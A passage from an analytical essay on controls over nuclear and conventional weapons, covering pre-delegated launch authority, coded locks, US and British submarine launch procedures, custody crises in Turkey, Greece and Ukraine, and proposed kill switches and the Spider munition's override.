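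Bundy and McNamara objected that commanders would use the authority when they had the least reliable information. An attack severe enough to cut them off from the president would also deprive them of much of what they needed to know, such as whether a war had really begun and who had started it. The danger applied even to air defense, which Eisenhower considered the safest case. Christopher Bright's history of nuclear air defense weapons, as the National Security Archive describes it, raises the possibility that they were among the most dangerous nuclear weapons because they were so widespread and officers had advance authority to use them. During the Cuban missile crisis, senior defense officials wanted to meet a bomber attack with conventional weapons only, not realizing how completely the air defense plans depended on nuclear ones.

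Ellsberg also pointed out that delegation deters an enemy from striking Washington only if the enemy knows that others can retaliate, yet American presidents kept the arrangement secret and Johnson denied it. Secrecy gave up much of the deterrent benefit while leaving the risk of a mistake. Still, Soviet planners may have guessed that the arrangement existed, and even a secret delegation would have allowed retaliation after deterrence failed.

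The argument about a strike on Washington justifies only part of what Eisenhower approved. It supports letting commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack has cut off the president, but not letting a general in Europe use nuclear weapons first because tanks are advancing too fast for him to wait for an answer from a president who is safe. Johnson's advisers apparently came to a similar view in 1968, when they kept the emergency authority but removed permission for a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

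### Authority and codes

In 1959 American nuclear weapons had no permissive action links, so a commander with advance authority and weapons in the hands of his own troops needed nothing more from Washington to use them. Once weapons had coded locks, he also needed the codes. If the president had kept the only copy, one bomb could have killed the president and destroyed the codes, and the commander's written authority would have been useless. For pre-delegation to work with locked weapons, someone below the president must also hold the codes or be able to get them.

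In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe but left the European commander's emergency authority in place. The two policies were compatible only if that commander could obtain the codes without the president. In that case, the locks could stop a pilot, a mutinous ally or a junior officer, but not the general at the top of the command. Kennedy's order did not cover the Pacific, so it would not have restrained the major at Kunsan either. At Minuteman bases the enable code stayed in the launch centers until 1977, so the head of the Strategic Air Command could use his advance authority without anyone releasing a code to him.

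Authority is also much easier to take back than codes, because a president can cancel it with a letter, while distributed codes have to be replaced. Under Eisenhower's instructions, a commander's authority ended automatically when contact with the president returned, but any code he had already sent to his crews would have kept working. Blair wrote that when Clinton and Perry rolled back pre-delegation, they left the codes distributed among military commands. If he was right, the officers there lost their permission but could still unlock the weapons.

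A list of who holds the codes would show who could release locked weapons if discipline failed or the president died, which a presidential letter cannot show. Holding codes does not prove that an officer has advance authority, because command centers also need them to carry out the president's own orders. For decades, such a list would have omitted American missile submarines, because their crews needed no code from outside.

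## Submarines and British weapons without coded locks

Until the mid-1990s, American missile submarines went to sea with everything their crews needed to launch the missiles, and British submarines still do. Both navies forbade a launch without authority from the top of the government, but only the crew enforced that rule aboard the submarine.

### Why the US Navy went without locks

The worries that led to coded locks in Europe hardly applied at sea. No foreign pilots or custodians had access to a submarine's missiles, and nobody could easily seize a boat hidden in the ocean. The Navy had locks for some smaller weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, but activated them only when the weapons came ashore.

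The Navy's other reason was communication. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submarine usually has to raise an antenna or trail one near the surface to receive a full message. The U.S. Naval Institute (1988) published two opposing views of the problem. One author called the links to submarines "few, fragile, and one-way" and warned that a boat cut off from them would have to sit out the war. The large transmitters on land would not last long under attack, leaving only a few relay aircraft that needed fuel, runways and rested crews. Rear Admiral W. J. Holland disagreed, writing that a submarine on alert was in constant communication and began to receive a message before the missile silos did. A submarine could also wait, since an order that arrives late is still useful if the enemy has not found the boat.

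John Weinstein, a Navy official writing for the Naval Submarine League in the late 1980s, reported that contact with submarines on alert had been "virtually unbroken" for two decades. If he was right, poor communication was a weak reason for going without a lock. The Navy could reply that a peacetime record is a poor guide to a nuclear war, but its rules did not let a crew fire without a message anyway. Agnew had told the officers in Europe that waiting for a code is no different from waiting for an order, and his answer applied here too. Poor communication is a much stronger objection to locks for a country that wants its submarines to be able to fire after all contact with home has ended.

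### Several officers and several keys

Weinstein quoted two unclassified Navy memoranda, from 1984 and 1986, on what submarine crews did instead of using coded locks. When a launch order arrived, a two-man team authenticated it, and the captain and the executive officer, his second-in-command, each checked it. Another two-man team worked out which missiles the order covered, and the captain and executive officer verified the result. Both officers then had to authorize the launch to the crew in set wording.

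Access to the keys was also divided. Only a two-man team could get the fire control system keys, only the captain could get the launcher keys, and only the weapons officer controlled the firing key. The captain could stop the launch at any point. When PBS NewsHour watched a drill aboard the USS *Pennsylvania*, the weapons officer held a trigger that looked like a black joystick.

All this counted as use control, though it involved no code. The Department of Defense lists another method without codes, which is to remove critical components and store them separately until an authorizing message arrives.

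Nothing aboard would have stopped the people who held the keys and authenticated the order if they had all agreed to launch. Going by the list in the 1986 memorandum, there were perhaps five to seven of them. The memorandum's claim that the measures could stop a group as well as an individual is therefore too strong. The rest of the crew had to do their jobs too, but most were not an independent check, because a sailor who hears over the loudspeaker that the president has ordered a launch can't tell whether it is true. A radio operator, though, might know that no message has come in.

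During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to force it to the surface. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, three senior officers had to agree to fire, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

In the other case, in 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base mistakenly loaded six missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a plane. The plane flew to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the mistake for 36 hours. If five people each independently miss an error one time in ten, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. The checks at Minot were not independent, and several people skipped theirs because they relied on others to check. The airmen had also replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist.

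Carelessness is probably a smaller danger on a submarine than a shared mistake, because a launch order would get far more attention than a routine transfer of missiles. If everyone aboard believes that war has started, their judgments are no longer independent, and adding more officers helps less than it would if they were.

### The Trident lock

Holland later recalled that the complaints about submarines began in the late 1970s, first from supporters of land-based missiles and then from academics. In *On Crimson Tide*, a letter published by the Naval Submarine League, he wrote that these critics never accepted the Navy's position that an unauthorized launch would require too many people to take part. He thought adding mechanical locks played down the selection and training of crews.

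The Navy lost the argument after the Cold War. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to review protection against unauthorized and accidental use of nuclear weapons. It considered whether to put coded devices on weapons at sea and whether to fit missiles with devices that could destroy them after launch, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee recommended a device that would prevent a submarine from launching a missile without a message from outside the boat. Little is public about what became of the idea of destroying missiles in flight.

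Much of the committee's report is still classified, so its full reasoning is unknown. But the committee judged that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, which removed much of the old worry that a code might not get through.

In September 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry announced the results of the Nuclear Posture Review, a study of American nuclear forces. The review recommended coded control devices for all nuclear weapons systems, "including submarines", by 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994). It also called for better locks on Minuteman missiles and B-52 bombers. NTI concludes that the Navy finished equipping its missile submarines with the devices in 1996 or 1997.

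The device apparently works like the codes for Minuteman missiles and bombers, which control the launch system rather than the warhead. Before the change, a few officers acting together had everything they needed to launch. Now they also need a code from a headquarters ashore, so they would have to find an accomplice there or break the lock.

A crew can no longer launch by normal procedure without an outside message, but a determined crew might still be able to defeat the lock. According to a summary of a book about one of the submarines, written by a contributor to the website SQLServerCentral, the submarine's captain thought the whole crew working together could in theory overcome all the safeguards. This evidence is second-hand, but the claim is plausible because the crew has tools, skilled technicians, and weeks at sea when nobody outside can interrupt them. The lock should work much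 better against a small group, because the conspirators would have to break it without their shipmates noticing.

### Britain's bicycle-lock key

Britain never adopted coded locks for its own weapons. Its WE.177 bomb, which entered service in 1966, needed only a small cylindrical key. UK Defence Journal compares the lock to a bicycle lock. It might have delayed someone who had the bomb without the key, but it gave London no control over anyone who had both. Britain withdrew the last of these bombs in 1998.

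The government had considered stronger controls. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), reporting on an investigation by the BBC programme *Newsnight*, quotes the Royal Navy's reply that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders. The government dropped the plans. American officers had taken similar offense at locks, but Kennedy overruled them.

For years the government would not say whether its Trident submarines had coded locks. When Lord Kennet asked in the House of Lords, a minister answered that the government did not comment in detail on command and control, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. *Newsnight* reported in November 2007 that submarine commanders could launch without a code from the prime minister's office. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) carried the Ministry of Defence's reply that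 such safeguards were "not relevant" to Trident because a launch needed a coordinated effort by "key individuals" from a crew of 150. The US Navy had relied on the same argument, and it is weak in both cases because the size of the crew matters less than how many of them can tell a real order from a false one.

### The letter in the safe

Only the prime minister can order a British nuclear strike (The Japan Times, 2025). In a crisis, he can name deputies to make that decision if he is killed. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) is the fullest public account of the system. John Gower is a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence.

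By his account, the prime minister authenticates the order, and from then on two people handle it at every stage. Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate it again and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic equipment. Britain therefore checks an order about as carefully as the United States does. It differs in the enabling step, because its missiles do not need a secret value from the order.

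Gower attributes the absence of locks to the policy of "last resort". Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes letters telling the submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters are handwritten and identical, and each of the four submarines keeps its copy in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. Before opening the letter, a captain must complete a long series of checks to establish that such an attack has probably happened.

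The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* lists the known options, which include retaliating, not retaliating, joining the US Navy if it still exists, sailing to Australia, and using the captain's own judgment. A captain ordered to retaliate decides only whether the conditions for opening the letter have been met, while one told to use his own judgment also decides whether to retaliate, an authority about as broad as any the US has pre-delegated.

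The letters can deter an enemy whatever their contents, as long as those contents stay secret. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008), former defence secretary Denis Healey said in a BBC documentary that he would not have retaliated if the decision had come to him. He could safely say so decades later, but a serving prime minister who said the same would defeat much of the letter's purpose.

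### Cutting off the message

General Lemnitzer objected to locks in Europe because the loss of a headquarters could leave troops with weapons they could not use. His objection is stronger for submarines, because an enemy could disarm one by destroying a headquarters, without finding the submarine. According to Anderson, British officials worried that under the American system a commander might be unable to arm his missiles once the government was gone, so Britain keeps the arming material aboard in the officers' safes.

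The danger is greater for Britain because it normally has only one missile submarine on patrol. Suppose that after an attack each submarine at sea has an even chance of receiving a message from home. A country with one boat on patrol then has a 50 percent chance of being unable to retaliate. For a country with eight, the chance that none receives the message is about 0.4 percent. These figures are invented, and the loss of a shared transmitter could cut off several boats at once, so the real American advantage would be smaller. But the difference in fleet size helps explain why the United States could accept a lock that Britain refused.

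Britain could not easily have put coded locks on its submarines' weapons and still let the crews fire them if the country were destroyed. If the code is kept in a safe aboard, the lock depends on the officers guarding the safe. A timer could release the code after a long radio silence, but then enemy jamming or a broken antenna could also release it. Someone aboard has to judge whether silence means that the country has been destroyed. Robert Forsyth, who served as second-in-command of a submarine with Polaris missiles, Trident's predecessor, writes that one of the checks was to listen for BBC radio.

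Since 1994 the missiles have had no targets set in peacetime, and they are now at several days' notice to fire. Gower calls this a political signal of restraint and says that no physical restriction prevents a faster launch.

### Loyalty and secrecy

The British system relies on crews to do what the prime minister has ordered, and no inspection can confirm in advance that they will. Forsyth wrote in a published reply to Gower that he and his captain had privately agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. If an order came while the BBC was broadcasting as normal, they would wait, and might even break radio silence to ask.

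Gower called the agreement insubordination and said it had left a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security. Forsyth answered that the two officers had been preparing responsibly for an order that did not fit their briefing. The agreement stayed private while they served, even though the ministry had an independent team analyze every patrol. The team could measure how reliably messages reached the boat but could not detect what the officers had decided to do in response.

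The two men also disagree about what a captain should judge for himself. Gower argues that captains are not legally responsible for the choice of targets, because they do not know what the targets are. Forsyth thinks a captain who does not know the target cannot tell whether the order is lawful. Corbett (2020), another former submarine commander, writes in *A Very British Coup?* that a captain must simply obey, and so has to trust that the prime minister took expert advice.

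Secrecy makes these arrangements hard for outsiders to check. Gower writes that the letters date from the start of the submarine force in the late 1960s, while Forsyth, who served in it, says they came later. The public cannot settle even the date, or judge whether the checks before opening a letter are good enough.

A coded lock would give inspectors something to test, but it would not have dealt with Forsyth's agreement, because a lock that stops a crew from firing without orders can't make them fire when ordered to. American submarines have needed an outside code since the 1990s, but they still depend on their officers to turn the keys.

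## Locked weapons in doubtful custody: Greece and Turkey, Ukraine, Incirlik

Nuclear weapons stored in another country, unlike those on American and British submarines, depend partly on a foreign government and army for their security. A coded lock matters most when that government and army can no longer be trusted. American officials faced this problem in Greece and Turkey in 1974 and at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey in 2016. Russia faced it in Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up. None of these crises led to an unauthorized nuclear explosion, but locks were only one of several possible reasons.

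### Two allies at war over Cyprus

On July 15, 1974, the military junta that ruled Greece organized a coup in Cyprus, an island with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority. Turkey invaded five days later. Both countries belonged to NATO and had American nuclear weapons on their soil. President Nixon was three weeks from resigning, so Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, largely ran the American response. He often disagreed with Defense Secretary James Schlesinger about it.

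*The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, by the OSD Historical Office, is the Pentagon's official account of the crisis. The director of the CIA warned that Turkey might go beyond Cyprus and attack Greek airfields. When Turkish troops landed, Schlesinger sent an urgent order to the US European Command, but censors have blacked out its main words. The remaining text refers to aircraft in both countries and to removing something "from surface-to-air missiles in Greece". He probably wanted nuclear warheads taken off aircraft and missiles that were ready for use, though the remaining text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor locks. Kissinger told the British foreign secretary that nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured", according to a document published by the National Security Archive. The published summary does not explain how.

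On July 21 Schlesinger and Kissinger argued about a further step, which is also censored in the record. They expected to have to tell the Soviets, who "would regard this as quite a plum". That could describe withdrawing the nuclear weapons, but it could also describe closing American bases. That afternoon Washington gave both governments 12 hours to accept a ceasefire, along with a threat that is censored in the record, and both accepted.

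The evidence about locks comes from a memoir by Thomas Reed, who later became secretary of the Air Force. According to the Columbia University survey's summary, Schlesinger learned during the fighting that many tactical weapons had no permissive action link, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons. The identification of the countries as Greece and Turkey is the survey's presumption, but no other two NATO members fought each other that year.

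The Pentagon finished fitting the locks about two years later. The crisis may well have sped up the work, since the secretary of defense discovered a gap because of it. But many of the weapons still had only the mechanical locks Wiesner had accepted as a stopgap.

### "The discretion to start shooting"

The worry about custody returned a year later. In February 1975 Congress cut off military aid and arms sales to Turkey because Turkey had used American equipment in its invasion of Cyprus. In July, after the House of Representatives refused to ease the ban, Turkey suspended American operations at several intelligence sites. Air bases with NATO missions, including Incirlik in the south, stayed open.

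On August 9 President Ford discussed the nuclear weapons in Turkey with Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Brown reported that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the weapons storage sites. If the American officer in charge of a site could not reach anyone outside, he had "the discretion to start shooting". Brown wanted to change those instructions so that the officer would hold fire unless he faced an obvious raid. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government there had been some mistake and then getting the weapons out, to avoid a "nasty incident".

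Brown's concern shows how a lock can help even if nobody ever tries to open it. An officer guarding an unlocked bomb must assume that anyone who takes it can use it, so he may have to treat two lost soldiers as the start of an attack. If the bomb has a good lock, the other side can hold it for a while without being able to set it off. His superiors then have time to telephone the Turkish government, and he has less reason to fire on allied troops. Whether the weapons at those sites had locks by August 1975 is not public.

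Turkey did not try to seize the weapons. Brown thought the Turks had "acted very responsibly", and they also had practical reasons to be careful, since the United States supplied 90 percent of their military's equipment and they wanted deliveries to resume. The embargo may have weakened this restraint, because a government that has already lost its supplies has less to lose by seizing a weapon. In both years, the documented protection came from American guards, plans to move the weapons, and Turkey's restraint.

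### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Most were tactical weapons, and Russia had removed all of these by May 1992. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, then a Ukrainian official, told RFE/RL that Russia was said to be determined to take them "at any cost". A review he ordered recommended canceling the transfer, but Russian teams were already at work.

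Tactical weapons would have been the easiest for Ukraine to keep, since they can sit in storage for decades with little upkeep. It is unclear how well locks protected them. According to the Columbia University survey, American officials offered the Soviet Union information about coded locks as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested. Reed wrote that they relied instead on "people watching people who watched still other people", though a former Soviet general implied that there were technical controls at some point. If the controls on these weapons were weak, Russia had good reason to remove them quickly, and doing so did more than any lock to keep Ukraine from using them.

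The long-range weapons stayed longer. They included 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24 missiles with ten, according to a contemporary report in Time. That makes 1,240 warheads on missiles. Ukraine also had several hundred cruise missiles and bombs for aircraft.

Mariana Budjeryn, a scholar of Ukraine's disarmament, explains in the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* that command lines ran directly from the units in Ukraine to Moscow. People who had helped draft Ukraine's 1990 declaration of sovereignty told her that this was one reason they had promised to give up nuclear weapons. As long as the missiles stayed, part of the armed forces on Ukrainian soil would answer to Moscow.

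### What Ukraine could block and what it could not launch

In April 1992 Ukraine absorbed the strategic units on its territory into its own army, according to the journal Russia in Global Affairs. By mid-1993 many missile units, including units with physical custody of warheads, had taken Ukrainian military oaths, according to the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard University. Operational control remained in Moscow, so Ukrainian troops were guarding weapons that only Russia could order into use.

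Ukraine had a formal veto over a launch because an agreement that the former Soviet republics signed in Minsk in December 1991 required the Russian president to get the consent of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before using the weapons. Crews who had sworn loyalty to Ukraine might also have refused a Russian order. But neither the agreement nor an oath was a technical barrier, and nobody found out whether Moscow could have launched the missiles over Ukraine's objection.

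Ukraine had much more control over the sites. It could delay the removal of the warheads, and it stopped Russian engineers from doing routine maintenance on the missiles. It could not launch the missiles because it did not have the codes.

Estimates of how long it would have needed vary, partly because they measure different things:

- Senior Russian officers told Time that Ukraine was trying hard to break the codes, especially those for aircraft weapons, and would need six months to a year.
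- Western analysts thought Ukraine could break the codes and establish complete operational control in 12 to 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023).
- The Belfer Center concludes that Ukraine had the scientific and technical capacity to develop the missing parts of a nuclear weapons program in "a relatively short time".

Controlling an arsenal requires communications, target data, maintenance and eventually replacement warheads, as well as deciphered codes. That may explain why the analysts' estimate is longer than the officers'. The sources had reasons to favor short estimates. Russian officers wanted other governments to take the danger seriously, and Euromaidan Press argues that Ukraine gave up something valuable. Still, all three contradict the common claim that the weapons were useless to Ukraine without Russian codes.

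If Ukraine had begun a full effort when it took over the units in April 1992, it would have gained control of the weapons by October 1993, even by the longest estimate. The last warheads did not leave until 1996. If these estimates are right, the codes alone could not have stopped a determined Ukraine from making the weapons usable before then. Ukraine either never made an all-out attempt or gave it up.

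### Leverage without the codes

Ukraine's leaders may not have needed usable weapons to get what they wanted. *Interpreting the Bomb*, by Sinovets and Budjeryn, questions the assumption that every government thinks about nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, as American strategists do, and also considers ownership. A government that wants compensation or security promises can bargain with weapons it cannot fire, as long as others badly want to remove them. The Belfer Center writes that Ukraine hesitated to disarm because it feared Russia and wanted a fair deal. Ukraine's bargaining power came from custody of the weapons, so the codes did not reduce it.

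According to Euromaidan Press, the United States pressed Ukraine to disarm by threatening it with international isolation, and Russia threatened to cut off its oil and gas. A 1993 poll found that 45 percent of Ukrainians preferred nuclear status and 35 percent preferred disarmament, so public opinion alone does not explain the government's decision to disarm. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia gave it security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, signed the same day.

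Delay had drawbacks for Ukraine too. Soviet warheads needed complicated maintenance, which one directorate in Moscow had managed, and urgent repairs had to be done where the weapons were made. According to Russia in Global Affairs, Ukraine's takeover of the units disrupted this work. Ukraine protected its negotiating position by keeping Russian engineers away from the missiles, but this let the weapons deteriorate. A coded lock does not make an aging warhead safer, which matters more the longer a dispute lasts.

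Even so, the codes denied Ukraine a ready-made nuclear force in its first months of independence, when its relations with Russia were unsettled and nobody had agreed on terms. Ukraine would have needed a long technical project to gain control, and Russia and the United States had a good chance of noticing it. They could have used that time to offer money and assurances, or to make threats. If Ukraine had inherited missiles that its own crews could fire at once, the other governments would have had to negotiate with a nuclear power from the first day.

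### A base commander under arrest

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government, but the coup failed by the next day. The authorities sealed off Incirlik for several hours and stopped all flights. They then arrested the Turkish commander of the base, General Bekir Ercan Van, and 11 other service members stationed there, as reported in WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017).

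*U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports that Incirlik held about 50 American B61 bombs. The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* (2016) reported that the bombs were in 21 vaults, 68 miles from the Syrian border. Turkey had worried Washington before. After the country's 1960 coup, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said that NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out. Norstad denied it and said that officers had only made a routine check of the evacuation plans.

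In 2016, someone trying to misuse a bomb at Incirlik would have faced several obstacles before needing the code. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals, estimated that about 130 American personnel defended the weapons full-time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016). They guarded a separate zone with double fences and motion detectors, which the Air Force had reportedly upgraded the year before. The bombs were kept in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters. The Belfer Center notes that they were about 12 feet long and hard to move without proper equipment.

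Incirlik also had no American or Turkish aircraft equipped to deliver the bombs, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'*. This was partly because of how the air forces had deployed their planes, and it could have been different at another base or in another decade.

The guards could probably have stopped a small group, but they could not have held out indefinitely against the Turkish army. If a large force had taken the vaults, the coded locks would have become the main barrier to a nuclear explosion. Public accounts differ on how strong the locks were. Business Insider described them as decades-old devices that people could get around, while the Los Angeles Times reported modernized safeguards. Outsiders can't settle this, but the coup collapsed so quickly that plotters would have had little time with a bomb even if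 they had reached one.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes between intruders who want to steal a bomb, set it off where it is, or wreck it. A coded lock is meant mainly to stop those who want to set it off. Thieves might still have used a locked bomb for blackmail, and conventional explosives could have scattered its radioactive material.

One advantage of the locks over the other defenses was that they depended very little on the host country. When Turkey cut the base's outside electricity for nearly a week, the Americans ran on backup generators, and a Pentagon spokesman said that a long outage might force them to make adjustments. Lights, cameras and motion detectors need a power supply, but the Columbia University survey reports that permissive action links run on small, long-lasting generators fueled by radioactive decay. The arrested general also had no code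 to hand over, because American commanders controlled the codes.

There is no public evidence that the plotters went near the vaults. The outcome was due mainly to the coup's failure and the Turkish government's wish to keep the alliance. Turkish officials assured Washington that American forces would keep their access to Incirlik, even as protesters outside the base demanded its closure.

### How much time, and for what?

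Nobody is known to have tried to open a locked American weapon in 1974 or 2016, so the safe outcomes are poor evidence that the locks worked. The 1974 crisis ended safely even though many of the weapons had no permissive action links at all. If each of the three crises had a one in twenty chance of leading to the unauthorized use of a weapon, with or without locks, there would still be about an 86 percent chance that all three ended safely. The one in twenty figure is invented, but the calculation shows why three safe outcomes are weak evidence about the locks.

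The case for locks rests largely on the time they give an owner after a weapon is lost. Without a lock, whoever takes the weapon may be able to use it almost at once. A lock delays that, which helps if the delay lasts longer than the owner needs to respond. The Turkish coup was over within a day, and the first ceasefire in Cyprus came two days after the invasion, so even a modest lock might hold long enough. Ukraine's disarmament took more than four years, and the lock had to withstand a government with its own scientists and missile industry. The codes could protect the weapons only in the opening stage, after which their security depended on diplomacy.

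The delay that locks provide also helps only if someone acts during it. In 1975 Schlesinger was ready to pull the weapons out of Turkey before anything went wrong. Locks can make such decisions easier to put off, because leaving the weapons in place seems less dangerous. Kristensen told the Los Angeles Times that the weapons at Incirlik had exceeded what Europe needed for two decades. After the coup attempt, rumors spread that the United States had removed them, in some versions to Romania. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent*, Kristensen wrote that the rumors were all wrong and about 50 bombs were still there. The National Security Archive gave the same number in October 2019, when a crisis over Syria again raised doubts about Turkey.

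## Technical limits on conventional weapons

The American bombs at Incirlik had coded locks, but an American M1 Abrams tank has no ignition key. A switch starts the engine, because a crew could too easily lose a key on the battlefield. In June 2014 the Iraqi army fled Mosul and left the insurgent group ISIS three divisions' worth of American equipment, including Abrams tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft cannons. ISIS paraded the weapons and then used them to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces.

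Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies the internet, responded later that year in Scientific American with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. He proposed building heavy weapons so that they can be disabled remotely. Such controls are still rare in conventional weapons, and the few documented cases help explain why.

### Tanks with an expiry date

In Zittrain's simplest design, a tank or missile stops working after a set date unless it receives a coded renewal signal from a satellite. The owner sends renewals routinely but stops sending them to stolen weapons. Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, apparently a post by Zittrain, suggests that the owning country could digitally sign a new code every six months or so, and that a crew could also enter it by hand.

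Zittrain cited permissive action links as evidence that the technology exists. These links keep a nuclear weapon locked until it receives a code. Zittrain's tank would instead remain usable unless an expected code failed to arrive, so its crew would not need to contact anyone at the moment of firing.

An enemy might hack the switch and turn off weapons that nobody has stolen. In an interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain argued that an expiry date limits this danger, because a hacker could at most keep a weapon running past its date. But an enemy could also jam the renewals, and the weapons would then stop working when they expired.

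A shorter renewal period disables captured weapons sooner, but it also raises the risk that an army's own weapons will stop working. ISIS took the dam about two months after Mosul fell. If the captured tanks had needed renewal every six months, with their expiry dates spread evenly, only about a third of them would have stopped working by then. A one-week period would have stopped them all, but a week of jamming or a careless supply officer could then have stopped the Iraqi army's own tanks in the middle of a battle.

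Reliability is also a bigger problem for conventional weapons because armies use them so often. If a lock wrongly blocked one use in a thousand, a nuclear force might never notice, but an army that fires 5,000 shells a day would average five failures daily.

A captor can also try to remove the lock. Zittrain accepted that hackers often regard physical possession as "game over", but he thought a lock could still be worthwhile if removing it took a thief enough time and effort. Designers of nuclear weapons have the same aim, and their task is easier because a nuclear weapon is very hard to set off by improvised means. Conventional explosives are much easier to set off. One commenter on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) thought most adults with hand tools could replace the part that blocked the detonator. Another thought a kill switch could work only in a weapon that needs a massive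 amount of software, such as the F-35 fighter, and asked which country would buy a weapon that the United States could disarm at will.

Zittrain considered three possible holders of the kill switch. If the buyer held it, the Iraqi government could have disabled the tanks in ISIS's parade. If the supplier held it, weapons would become "a service rather than a product", and he expected many buyers to go elsewhere. If the United Nations Security Council held it, he expected vetoes to block its use in most cases. In an interview for Johnson and Alluri's *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (2015), he said the switch should be completely open and buyers had to be "down with the plan".

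He also worried that kill switches might lead governments to export more weapons by making exports seem less risky. Nuclear locks had a similar effect in Europe. If thieves then learned to bypass the kill switches, the result would be worse than having no switches.

Armed forces may also drop a technical limit when it hinders their own troops. Another of Schneier's readers cited GPS, which once gave civilians a deliberately less accurate signal. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US military was short of military receivers and many soldiers used civilian ones, so it turned the restriction off for the duration of the war.

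### Shoulder-fired missiles

The case for a technical limit seems strongest for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, because a single person can carry one and use it against an airliner. Zittrain mentioned an analyst's suggestion to arm Syrian rebels with Stinger missiles that would check their location by GPS and not work outside the war zone.

A reader of Schneier's post pointed out that cheap jammers can block GPS. If the missile will not fire without a signal, the Syrian government can disable the rebels' missiles by jamming them. If it fires anyway, a terrorist in Newark can defeat the restriction just by buying a jammer. This argument is sound, although a blog comment carries little authority. The same reader objected to expiry dates because missiles may sit in a bunker for twenty years without power to run an internal clock. Engineers could fit a small clock with its own battery,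 but someone would then have to maintain it for decades.

Neither limit became standard. For now, as Zittrain noted, the main technical obstacle to using old missiles may be that their batteries run down and are hard to replace. This roughly limits how long a missile remains usable, but no government can shorten or extend that period remotely.

### Spider and the "battlefield override"

The US Army developed a munition called Spider to replace anti-personnel landmines. A Spider field has up to 63 control units, each with six small grenade launchers, according to *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The units shoot out tripwires. When someone touches a wire, the unit sends an encrypted alert to a soldier with a laptop, who decides whether to fire. With a repeater, the soldier can be about 4 kilometers away, according to Defense Industry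 Daily's *Along Came A Spider*.

A soldier in the field controls the munition and does not need a code from headquarters. The soldier's control is meant to prevent the munition from killing whoever walks into it, including civilians.

The original design also had a "battlefield override", a software setting that let the tripwires fire the grenades directly. According to Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines*, the Pentagon told Congress in 2001 that, without this setting, Spider "would be insufficient to meet tactical operational conditions and electronic countermeasures". That is, an enemy might jam the link between the soldier and the grenades. General Lemnitzer had made much the same objection to nuclear locks in 1962.

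Officials later assured Congress that the operator could regain control "at any time". But the operator can't switch the override off while an enemy is jamming the link, and jamming was the situation that was supposed to justify the override.

Human Rights Watch (2006) argued that the override made Spider the kind of anti-personnel mine prohibited by the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States has not joined. The American Prospect (2006) found that an Army magazine's description of Spider did not explain who would decide to use the override or on what grounds. A campaigner told the Prospect that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on "another conventional landmine with a switch".

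At the end of 2005 Congress required the Army to study the possible indiscriminate effects of such weapons before deciding on production. By 2008 the Army had removed the override, which DOT&E attributed to congressional interest and budget actions. The Pentagon changed Spider's casualty requirement to match what the system could do with an operator in control, and the Army paid for two years of research into ways to make up for the loss of the override. In 2009 the Army sent 66 partial systems, all without the override, to units fighting in Afghanistan, according to DOT&E.

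Spider worked even though it required a human decision. In tests in May 2010, soldiers achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 missions, but they had trouble keeping the equipment running.

| Test | What the Army wanted | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Control units that soldiers can reuse up to seven times before repair | 9 of 30 units met the requirement |
| May 2010 | Control units that disable themselves when someone tampers with them | 22 of 43 new units disabled themselves although nobody had tampered with them |
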